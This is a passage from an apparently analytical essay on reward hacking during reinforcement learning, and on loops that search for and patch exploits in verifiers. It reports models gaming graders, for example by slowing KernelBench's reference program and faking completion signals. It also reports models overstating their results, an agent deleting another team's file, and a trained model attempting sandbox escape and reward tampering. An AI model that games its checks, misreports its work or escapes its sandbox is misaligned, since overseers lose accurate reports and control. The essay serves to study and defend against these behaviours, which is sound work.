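The person notices the exploit and judges it to be wrong, and the algorithm handles attribution. The smallest change that corrects a wrong ranking is to lower the reward for what happened in the rejected attempt, so the rest of the reward stays mostly as it was. When GPT-4 rewrites a reward in *Eureka*, nothing similar stops it from dropping an earlier patch.

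Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known exploits. In one task, the original reward was average traffic speed, and the self-driving cars raised it by blocking a motorway slip road so that other vehicles could not join. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference in all four tasks. The method also matched or beat every other preference-learning method in the comparison, usually with fewer preferences.

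But the researchers simulated the preferences in these tests from the true reward, with some random noise, and no people took part. A simulated judge adds up the true reward over every step of an attempt, which in the diabetes task means 5,760 steps of insulin dosing. A person comparing two such records could easily miss the difference. The experiments therefore show that the method can repair a reward once it has suitable judgements, but not how often people would supply them.

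The method also guarantees that the policy will do at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward once it stops changing between rounds. This assumes that the comparisons are free of noise and rank attempts by how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour, along with some further technical assumptions. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to find every exploit, but it also doesn't guarantee any improvement over the reference policy.

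Even judgements based on the true reward did not make every repair last. On the diabetes task, training a policy on the repaired reward for longer than in the repair rounds eventually made the results worse. The comparisons had covered only behaviour that policies had reached by the end of those rounds.

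## Which exploit training finds after a patch

According to Premise 4, training moves a policy towards whatever still earns reward, and this may have happened during longer training on the repaired diabetes reward. But a flawed reward usually has several flaws, and a designer can't tell from the premise which one the policy will exploit next, or how soon.

The most direct evidence comes from maths experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model judged the answers of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the researchers measured the judge's flaws and the policy's habits and used both to predict which flaw the policy would exploit first.

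### Exposure

An exploit earns a reward only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The share of the policy's answers that use the exploit is its *propensity*, and the share of those answers that the judge accepts as correct is its *false-positive rate*. Their product is the *exposure*. Multiplied by the number of answers N in each training step, it gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

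exposure per step = N × propensity × false-positive rate

This number matters because training scores each answer relative to its group, as in the earlier example of eight wrong answers. Here the policy writes eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, so N is 256. An answer's score relative to its group is called its *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

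When an exploit is rewarded, the policy produces it slightly more often at the next step and so collects more rewards with it. The exploit that collects rewards fastest at the start therefore tends to extend its lead. In the main runs, the winning exploits had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they took hold, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took.

Suppose the policy produces exploit A in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Exploit B appears in 1.2% of answers, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The last row uses the formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their main runs, ln(step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure per step).

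| | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per step that use it | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Rewarded answers per step (exposure) | 6.1 | 2.8 |
| Predicted step at which it takes hold | 43 | 99 |

The policy should learn A first, at step 43, although someone who had tested only the judge would expect trouble from B. Patching B alone would not change when the policy learns A. If a patch blocks A completely, B still has an exposure of 2.8, and the policy should learn it at around step 99. Blocking A therefore removes more than two-thirds of the total exposure and delays the first exploitation by about 56 steps.

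### Planting the exploits

Lyu and colleagues planted the 14 kinds of empty answer, which ranged from bare symbols to instructions addressed to the grader, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples. Most of the examples were the policy's own correct answers, and each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set. They trained three starting policies this way, rotating the percentages so that every kind appeared once at each level. The judges' flaws stayed the same throughout, so any difference between starting policies in which exploit won had to be mainly due to the change in how prone the policy was to each exploit.

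The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Combining four judges, two problem sets (hard and easy) and three starting policies gave 24 runs. Nine more tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were the controls with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. An exploit counted as having taken hold when the share of answers that were wrong, used the exploit and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

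Exploitation took hold in 12 runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the runs it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not independent tests. But six further runs, each with its own starting policy and only two planted exploits, gave the same result. In each pair, one exploit had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate, and the one with the higher exposure always took hold first.

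The false-positive rate is still a useful guide to which exploits take hold at all. In the first 24 runs, when an exploit that took hold was compared with one that did not, it had a higher false-positive rate in about 94% of comparisons and higher exposure in 97%.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would learn to exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned for checking answers, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary work, while the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. Yet the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted kinds of exploit on more than 60% of problems, far more often than the original did. Ordinary answers rarely contain these exploits, so accepting them barely affects the accuracy figure.

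A larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, was also vulnerable. It rejected nearly every kind of planted exploit but accepted one kind on 85% of problems.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 cases in which an exploit took hold were on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. No exploit took hold on easy problems, which the policy had solved in five to seven attempts, even though some exploits there had exposures as high as 9.4 per step.

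The cause seems to be the comparison within each group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

An accepted answer's advantage is 1.62 when the judge accepts two of the eight answers in the group, but only 0.54 when it accepts six. An accepted exploit therefore counts for more on a hard problem, where most of the other answers fail. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so each accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

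On easy problems, training may make an exploit less common. The judge accepts exploit A 60% of the time. If it accepts 64% of the policy's answers on average, A does slightly worse than an average answer, and training should make it rarer. Exploit B would still become more common, but slowly.

Lyu and colleagues also took their hard and easy problems from different sources, which could account for some of the difference. Still, the group arithmetic gives a plausible reason to expect reward hacking where the policy cannot yet do the task. By the same arithmetic, a patch that rejects honest answers along with the exploit should make every remaining exploit that the judge accepts count for more, because the task becomes harder to pass.

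### Blocking one exploit

To imitate a patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs on hard problems, adding a rule that rejected every answer of one kind. They kept the starting policy and the judge essentially unchanged and recorded their predictions in advance.

| What the rule blocked | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit that had won the original run | 2 | A different exploit took hold, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other |
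| The exploit that the judge accepted most often | 2 | The original winner won again |

The researchers checked for exploitation only every ten steps, so these delays amount to one and two checks. In the other two runs, the rule removed the flaw that would have appeared worst in a test of the judge, but the policy learned the same exploit as before.

Exposure predicted which exploit would win in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the researchers had blocked the original winner. The exploit with the next-highest exposure never took hold, and the third-ranked one won instead. The judge accepted the predicted exploit on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the policy's ordinary answers. High exposure is therefore not enough when an exploit does little better than an ordinary answer.

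The false-positive rate predicted none of the four winning exploits, but this makes it look like a worse predictor than it is, because the researchers had chosen runs where it and exposure gave different predictions.

The patch was better than most reward writers could expect. It covered a whole kind of exploit, not just one wording, and the program that detected each kind agreed with human labels on all 150 answers in a blind check. But it delayed exploitation only briefly, because training soon found other planted exploits. For a judge with only one serious flaw, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same patch might have ended the problem.

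*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar case outside this experiment. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

Each masked run restarted from a policy that had not yet learned to exploit the judge. This makes the runs reasonably comparable to most of the reward-writing loops described earlier, which also train a new policy after each revision. A patch in the middle of a run could work differently. If nearly every answer already uses the blocked exploit, the judge may reject all eight answers in a group. All eight then have zero advantage, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

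The experiment also differs from the repair of reward code. It used one small policy and known exploits, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. People who already knew the exploits wrote the blocking rule, so the experiment does not show whether a model would have recognised them.

Another reason reward code for a robot may behave differently is that many robot rewards rise gradually, while the judge's verdict on an empty answer is all or nothing. An agent that earns a little for each step forward can drift towards walking in circles even if it never walked a full circle at the start of training. Its initial propensity to walk in circles would then be a poor predictor of whether it ends up doing so.

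### When one exploit replaces another

Exposure predicts the first exploit to take hold but not necessarily the one in use at the end. In six of the runs, a second exploit took hold later, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first.

The group comparison also explains why exploit B can replace exploit A. Once A fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches A's own 60%, so another answer of type A is only average and gains nothing. B, at 90%, is well above average and gains whenever the policy produces it. B can't take over, however, if A has already eliminated it from the policy's answers. In one run, the policy had stopped producing the exploit that the judge accepted more often, and the first exploit remained dominant.

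An exploit that replaces another can start with fewer rewarded answers per step than the roughly two that exploits needed in the main runs. In three of the runs with two planted exploits, the second exploit to take hold had started with between 0.89 and 1.46 rewarded answers per step. It took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

In the example, a reward writer that inspects only the finished policy might find B everywhere, patch it and miss A. The next training run would then find A at its original exposure of 6.1, with no other exploit to replace it. Since one exploit tends to dominate each run, a reactive loop may reveal only one or two flaws per round, however many there are.

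Replacement also moves the policy towards exploits that the judge more reliably misses. If the reward writer is the same model as the judge, or tends to miss the same exploits, it may be least able to flag the ones the policy ends up using. Nobody tested this in the masked runs, but it is the closest these experiments come to a mechanism that favours unseen exploits.

### Exploits that the policy never produces

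An unseen exploit that the policy never produces has zero exposure and does no harm in that run, even if the judge would accept it every time. Lyu and colleagues trained the policy against their fine-tuned judge, which is easy to fool, without planting any exploits. Only 5 of 76,800 answers used any of the 14 kinds of exploit, and none of those kinds became common.

How long this protection lasts is less certain. At its natural propensity, the policy would have been exposed to at most about 0.03 rewarded answers per step across all 14 kinds. The timing formula gives roughly 10,000 steps before an exploit that rare takes hold, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It could take much longer, or never happen, because ordinary training may make the exploit even rarer.

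The same flaw can also be harmless with one policy and harmful with another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get reinforcement learning to produce any hacking. They suspected this was because they were using Qwen 3 models, since in separate fine-tuning tests the GPT-OSS models generalized hacking from one problem to others much more readily.

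Anthropic did not have this difficulty with a much larger model. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how the model learned to use exploits during large-scale reinforcement learning on many of the company's production environments that were vulnerable to them.

A model's propensity to cheat can change without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had passed. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. An agent that sees a record of past exploits may become more likely to try one, even if the record shows that they failed. In a repair loop, this is a reason to show the record to the reward writer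 but not to the policy.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for several models missing from the tracker's front page.

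| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is considerable, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test also counts behaviour other than fooling a scorer. In one case, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using.

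Earlier tests gave higher figures for older models from the same two companies. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five of them on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The tasks and the definition of cheating differed, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to measure how much the models improved. The propensity to cheat can also vary enormously between tasks. MIRI cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

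A real fall in propensity might leave many flaws unused for a whole training run. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 3.4 times less often than Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test. If the propensity for exploit A fell by the same factor, its exposure would drop from 6.1 to 1.8, just below the lowest exposure at which any exploit took hold first in the main runs.

But the judge would be just as easy to fool. If every propensity fell by the same factor, the exploits would stay in the same order, and a long enough run might still reach the first one. A different policy, or a model told to search for exploits, could use the flaw immediately.

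Gray Swan's figures also describe finished models, but exposure depends on the policy at the start of training and on what it learns during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. To estimate exposure, a developer would have to sample the policy before training, on the training problems.

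Some models may also behave better because they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative.

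*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use. This rate is low, but a training run can involve far more than 8,600 attempts, and it reinforces the ones that earn a reward.

The kind of cheating that declines matters as much as the overall rate. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, and hardly at all in most environments. Yet it seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If developers mainly train away the cheating they can recognise, models' tendency to cheat will fall most for the exploits that a repair loop was already likely to patch.

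## Adding a model that searches for exploits

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues described a loop that searches for exploits instead of waiting for training to reveal them. One language model tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a second patches the verifier, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass.

Adding a model that searches for exploits makes two of the three steps of recognition much easier. The model leaves a full trace of what it did, and because it was told to avoid doing the task, any reward it earns is suspect from the start.

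Such a model has many exploits to find. Zhong and colleagues gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to pass the tasks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers, but between them they cheated successfully on 323 tasks (16%).

### Attack, patch and check

One round of the loop goes as follows.

1. The *attacker* reads the task description and tries to earn the reward dishonestly. It gets up to three attempts, and on the later ones it can read summaries of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and counts the verifier as robust.
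2. The *fixer* reads the record of a successful attack and edits the verifier or the software environment around it. It cannot change the task description. If it concludes that the attacker solved the task honestly after all, it makes no patch.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly, once. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop reverts the patch, and the fixer tries again with the record of the failure.

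The loop allows at most ten such rounds per task. Before the first round, the solver gets four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it cannot solve. The attacker and the fixer are both Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models.

Step 2 still depends on a model's judgement. Some attackers ignore their instructions and solve the task honestly. In the audit of 1,968 tasks, a language-model judge classed a quarter of the passing attempts as honest. The fixer therefore needs a way to dismiss false alarms. But if it dismisses the attacker's successes three rounds in a row, the loop stops and counts the verifier as robust. An exploit that Gemini 3 Flash mistakes for honest work would go unfixed even though the attacker had found it.

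### Reading the verifier and sharing patches

An agent in training normally sees the task but not the code that scores it. A *blind* attacker works under the same restriction and has to guess what the verifier checks. Zhong and colleagues use a *verifier-aware* attacker, which can read the verifier's code but not edit it.

KernelBench, the benchmark of code for graphics processors, scores a submission by dividing the running time of a reference program by the running time of the submission. In one task, a verifier-aware attacker raised this ratio by slowing down the reference program, and recorded a speedup of 93,862 times. Verifier-aware attackers used this exploit twice. A blind attacker could in principle have used it too, but none of 49 blind attempts on that task did.

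The researchers prompt the attacker to ignore exploits that nobody could find without the code, such as overwriting a variable with an obscure name. They also withdraw its access to the code after the eighth round, so that the last rounds test the verifier against an attacker that can't see the code.

The other addition is a shared store of patches. When several tasks use the same scoring code, a fixer that finds a general patch can put it in the store, and the fixers on other tasks then merge it into their own verifiers. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the experiment started with the same verifier. By the end, fixers working on 45 of the tasks had contributed 171 changes. The final verifier for the first task, multiplying square matrices, contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

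Sharing also greatly increases the amount of searching, since attackers on a hundred tasks are in effect attacking one verifier.

### Results on KernelBench

Zhong and colleagues tested the patched verifiers using two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, as blind attackers. Some attackers were told only to cheat. Others also received a description of one of 15 exploits from public reports, which the loop's own models had not been given. An attack succeeded if the verifier reported at least a 12-fold speedup. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeeded, on the matrix task.

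| Loop that produced the verifier | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, known exploits | Opus 4.7, no hints | Opus 4.7, known exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original verifier) | 76% | 62% | 61% | 44% |
| Blind attacker, no sharing | 20% | 52% | 61% | 44% |
| Blind attacker, sharing | 0% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Verifier-aware attacker, no sharing | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Verifier-aware attacker, sharing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

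With both additions, a weak model produced a verifier that neither of the stronger models could fool. The loop also found exploits that were not in the public reports.

Each stronger model failed in all of its roughly 49 attempts without hints, but if none of 49 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploits began to take hold at about two rewarded answers in 256, or under 1%. The comparison overstates the danger, because a policy that nobody has told to cheat would try far less often than these attackers did. Still, 49 attempts cannot rule out an exploit that training would find.

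The attackers also got no feedback. Zhong and colleagues collected the submissions once and scored the same ones against every version of the verifier. This is a fair test of an attacker who has one try and can't see the verifier's code. A policy in training can't see the code either, but it gets a reward for each attempt and can learn from thousands of attempts which exploits still work.

### Patches that block exploits nobody listed

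The original KernelBench verifier let submitted code interfere with the reference program. The fixers' final verifier runs the two programs in separate processes, so the submission cannot access the reference program's memory. This blocks every kind of interference that depends on that access, whereas a narrower patch would look for one particular kind. Other patches in the final verifier are similarly broad. For instance, it saves clean copies of the functions it relies on before it loads the submission, and it draws random inputs that the submission cannot predict.

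Patches like these count against the strong form of the claim, that a repair loop removes *only* the exploits its writer can recognise. If the fixer recognises one case of interference and sees what made it possible, it can block all the exploits that the same flaw allows, even those it wouldn't recognise.

The fall from 62% to 0% on known exploits fits this account but doesn't establish it, because Gemini 3 Flash may have found many of the 15 itself or encountered the public reports in training. The October 2026 successor, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, provides cleaner evidence. There, moving the verifier into its own sandbox sharply cut the success of known exploits before any search began.

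Isolation protects a verifier from tampering, but it does not stop a submission from skipping the work and returning something close enough to the right answer. Three of the 15 public exploits do this. They rely on problems whose correct output is nearly the same for any input, and blocking them requires choosing better problems or comparing outputs more strictly.

How a test was built strongly affects whether a broad patch is available. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on ten benchmarks for agents, using Anthropic's Claude Code both to attack the benchmarks and to fix them. Their system, BenchJack, reads a benchmark's code, looks for eight recurring kinds of flaw and builds a working exploit. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task.

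After one round of patches, the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. Replaying only those exploits would have made the repair look successful. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. Others remained highly exploitable, especially where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same environment. Wang, Li and colleagues regard sharing an environment as a design choice that has to be reversed, because patching the surrounding code leaves the agent able to reach the evaluator.

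On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds reduced the share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of the benchmarks. BenchJack also did the final search, so a different attacker might still find exploits where it found none.

### Robust after two rounds

The second row of the KernelBench table is an example of this. With a blind attacker and no sharing, the loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then fooled it 61% of the time, the same rate as with the original verifier. Known exploits also worked for Opus as often as before.

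In the KernelBench experiment, the loop patched the exploits its attacker found and stopped when the attacker found nothing. The remaining exploits were no harder for another model to use than at the start. This is the experiment's best evidence for the claim.

One problem is that a reward function is judged robust after only three failed attempts to exploit it. Even an attacker with Opus's 61% success rate would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

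Bad luck is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 3 Flash did much better once it could read the verifier. Without sharing, the verifier-aware attacker kept the loop going until the eighth round, and the resulting verifier stopped every attack by Opus. The exploits the model can find evidently depend on what it gets to read, much as GPT-5 could object to the thrown package only after it had seen the video.

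The blind loop's verifier also affected the two stronger attackers very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without hints fell from 76% to 20%, while Opus's did not fall at all. Perhaps Gemini 3 Flash had found the exploits that Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to use but not the ones Opus tends to use. The evidence is weak because it comes from one verifier and two attackers, but it bears on how well one model can stand in for another.

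### Patches that reject honest work

The verifier used for the table's last row needed one more repair after the loop ended, because the version the loop produced rejected every honest solution in the test.

To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the benchmark's own reference solution. That solution never uses the standard method of submitting custom code for a graphics processor, even though the task instructions demonstrate it. The fixers wrote patches that blocked this method along with the exploits, and the loop kept the patches because the reference solution still passed. The researchers then showed Gemini 3 Flash an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest edit to the verifier that would let it pass. With that edit, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, about the same as the original verifier,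 and still stopped every attack.

The same edit had a very different effect on the verifier from the fifth round:

| Verifier | Gemini's attacks without hints that succeed | Gemini's honest solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, after the edit | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, after the edit | 0% | 98% |

At round 5, the verifier blocked attacks largely by rejecting everything, whether or not it was an attack. By round 8, the other patches were good enough that the excessive ones were no longer needed. No attacks succeeded in either round, so the attack success rate alone would not have shown this difference.

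The loop briefly corrected a mistake, but shared patches brought it back. In round 11, a fixer tested its verifier with an honest solution it had written for the purpose, saw the solution fail and narrowed the patch. Over the next two rounds, the fixer merged shared patches from tasks whose fixers had not run this test, and these patches overwrote the correction.

### Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench, a benchmark of varied command-line jobs, was a harder test. Its tasks share less scoring code, so a general patch covers less. Zhong and colleagues ran the full loop on 77 tasks, this time with Gemini 3 Flash as a real solver, and again tested the result with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

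| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that pass | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks with known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

Human researchers had proposed the eight known exploits, all of which hijack software that the verifier depends on. After the repairs, at least one of the eight still worked on 92% of the tasks. The agent and the verifier share an environment on this benchmark, as they did on the benchmarks that BenchJack's patches failed to secure. Zhong and colleagues point out that no agent was known to have used these eight exploits in practice, and that the loop does much better against attacks that models devise themselves, which are closer to what training would produce.

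One variant of the loop seems to have made things worse. When the attacker was blind but fixers still shared patches, the success rate of known exploits rose from 43% to 51%. Both figures exclude attempts that a language-model judge classed as honest solutions. According to the researchers, the blind attacker never tried this kind of exploit, so no patch covered it, while the patches for other exploits added new machinery that it could hijack. In the simple model with 22 exploits, patching one leaves the others unchanged, but here patching the exploits that the attacker could find may have made the ones it could not find easier to use.

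The patches also caused some honest solutions to be rejected, even though each patch was kept only if a solver could still complete the task. In a task about debugging a statistical model, some attackers had faked the signal that the calculation had finished. The fixer added a test that compares intermediate results with those of a reference solution. The test stops the fakes, but it also rejects sound solutions that set up the calculation a little differently. Because the solver makes only one attempt per patch, a patch that rejects a third of honest approaches still has a two-in-three chance of being kept, and such losses can add up over ten rounds.

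Across the three versions that the researchers compared, more thorough loops rejected more honest answers. The share of honest answers that passed fell from 79% to 77% with a blind attacker and sharing, to 73% with a verifier-aware attacker alone, and to 65% with a verifier-aware attacker and sharing. The 79% starting figure differs from the 76% above because it pools three runs. If a training run then uses the verifier, rejecting honest answers wastes some effort and also makes each surviving exploit count for more.

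No patch was possible for the task on secure file deletion, which asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The verifier would need access to the underlying storage to tell them apart, which it does not have, so the exploit will keep earning reward until somebody rebuilds the test.

### Would the policy find the same exploits?

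Zhong and colleagues say that the loop can defend only against exploits its attackers discover. They argue that this limitation matters less when the attacker and the policy belong to the same generation of models. Because both learned from similar data, they should find similar exploits, so the attacker is unlikely to miss those the policy would find.

A broad patch also blocks exploits that no attacker discovered, so the first statement is too pessimistic if taken literally. The blind loop on KernelBench shows that it can still be nearly true.

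The second argument is that a designer wants an attacker whose ideas are correlated with the policy's, even though correlated errors make one model a poor check on another's work. If both miss an exploit, the policy never reaches it, so it does no harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor results against patches prompted by its smaller relative give this some support. But the argument requires more than similar data, and it could fail in at least four ways.

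The attacker is usually a finished model that does not change, while reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever earns reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, the version tuned with reinforcement learning, 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that calls the comparison suggestive. The figures show a stronger tendency to exploit, not new kinds of exploit, but a model that cheats 20 times as often will probably find a few that the other model did not.

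The policy also gets far more attempts than the loop's attacker, which has at most 30 per task, three in each of ten rounds. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, with an average of about 59,000 answers each. If the attacker finds a certain exploit on 1% of its attempts, it has about a 74% chance of missing that exploit in all 30. A policy that nobody has told to cheat might produce the exploit a hundred times less often, once in 10,000 answers, but that is still about six times in an average run.

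Six rewarded answers may not be enough for an exploit to take hold. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits that started this rare did not do so within 300 steps. But in the experiments by Deng and colleagues, a policy that hardly cheated at first could discover an exploit and amplify it rapidly, and policies with higher starting rates sometimes took longer to cheat in half of their answers. Generating more answers per problem could make a policy reach that level sooner. The two results are compatible, since Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run and Deng and colleagues compared whole runs under different settings. But together they make it hard to name a starting rate below which an exploit is safe to ignore.

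A designer can narrow this gap by searching for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives similar advice to outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills. Before the real runs, they should have the model under test try at length to break out of the sandbox, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. A designer can also search without relying on the attacker's ideas. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for faults in a verifier before training starts by fuzzing, a standard software-testing method that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, though somebody still has to decide what kinds of input to generate.

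Third, this approach can fail when the policy is newer than the attacker. A verifier may stay in use for years, and a next-generation model could find exploits that the old attacker missed. Zhong and colleagues recommend updating the attacker periodically. Their results suggest that the gap is manageable, since a verifier-aware Gemini 3 Flash protected KernelBench against two stronger models. Repeating the search is also fairly cheap, since all their hardening runs and tests together cost about $5,000 in model calls.

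The fourth seems to me the most serious. A model told to cheat will try things that it classifies as cheating, but a policy can learn an exploit simply by being rewarded for it, even if no model involved would call it cheating. When Gemini monitored the clerical task, it classified padding as unfinished work. An attacker that classifies padding the same way has no particular reason to try it, and if it does, the fixer may mark the result as legitimate. This failure is more likely when the attacker, the fixer and the policy have had similar training, because they would then share the misunderstanding.

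KernelBench and Terminal Bench are poor tests for this problem because most of their exploits involve tampering or faked results, which a model can easily identify as cheating once it has the record. The problem would be more likely to appear where a model grades essays or advice and there is no clear line between pleasing the grader and doing the work well. Zhong and colleagues did not test such tasks.

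People can make the same mistake even when the search works. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking. In some cases, automated monitors had already flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false positive, and the flawed environment stayed in training.

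## Measuring what a repaired reward still lets through

Anthropic's detectors missed some other flawed environments entirely. In Anthropic's experience, environments that reward cheating, or that no honest attempt can solve, cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour. To see what such flaws can do, the company trained a large model on 80 real environments that monitoring or review had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Several of the company's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations.

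Somebody had recognised the flaws in all 80 environments, so the experiment could not test whether unrecognised flaws do less harm. They might, if a model has to understand that it is cheating before it learns to cheat more generally.

Watching a training run closely catches some of what detectors miss. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding disclaimer after disclaimer to satisfy a reward for honesty. But Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its cybersecurity incidents did.

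### When the search finds nothing

A completed repair loop shows only that its own attacker has stopped finding exploits, not how many are left. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up to the three-role loop from June, Chong Zeng and colleagues use a somewhat stricter stopping rule. Their loop labels the verifier "robust" once three attacks in a row have failed, at least one earlier patch has gone through, and no attack on the current version has earned the reward.

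Two of the tasks show how little can be concluded from the label. In one, the agent must write faster code for averaging a large array. The attacker first tampered with the reference answers, then learned to skip the work while the timer was running. After the fixer made five patches, the next three attacks failed and the loop stopped. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model from outside the loop, then found another exploit, which moved the work to a processor that the timer did not measure.

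The other task is to repair a program that manages worker processes. The loop made four patches and stopped with the same label. Opus then failed all three attempts, even though it could read the verifier's code and had succeeded three times out of three before the repairs.

Three failures are weak evidence here too, but a designer can learn something from Opus's failures that they can't learn from the failures of the loop's own attacker, because Opus had no part in deciding what to patch.

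Zeng and colleagues also measured how many benchmark tasks could be exploited before any repair. They told three leading models, which had no access to the verifiers, to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, and found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%). On Terminal Bench 2.0, which AI companies widely use to compare models, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks (53%).

The number of exploitable environments depends on what counts as confirmed. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset that also starts from 1,860 tasks and contains the same number of exploit records (3,632), lists 331 exploitable environments. These are the ones, out of 395 candidates, that a more thorough attack confirmed were exploitable. The June audit had found 323 in a slightly larger set of tasks.

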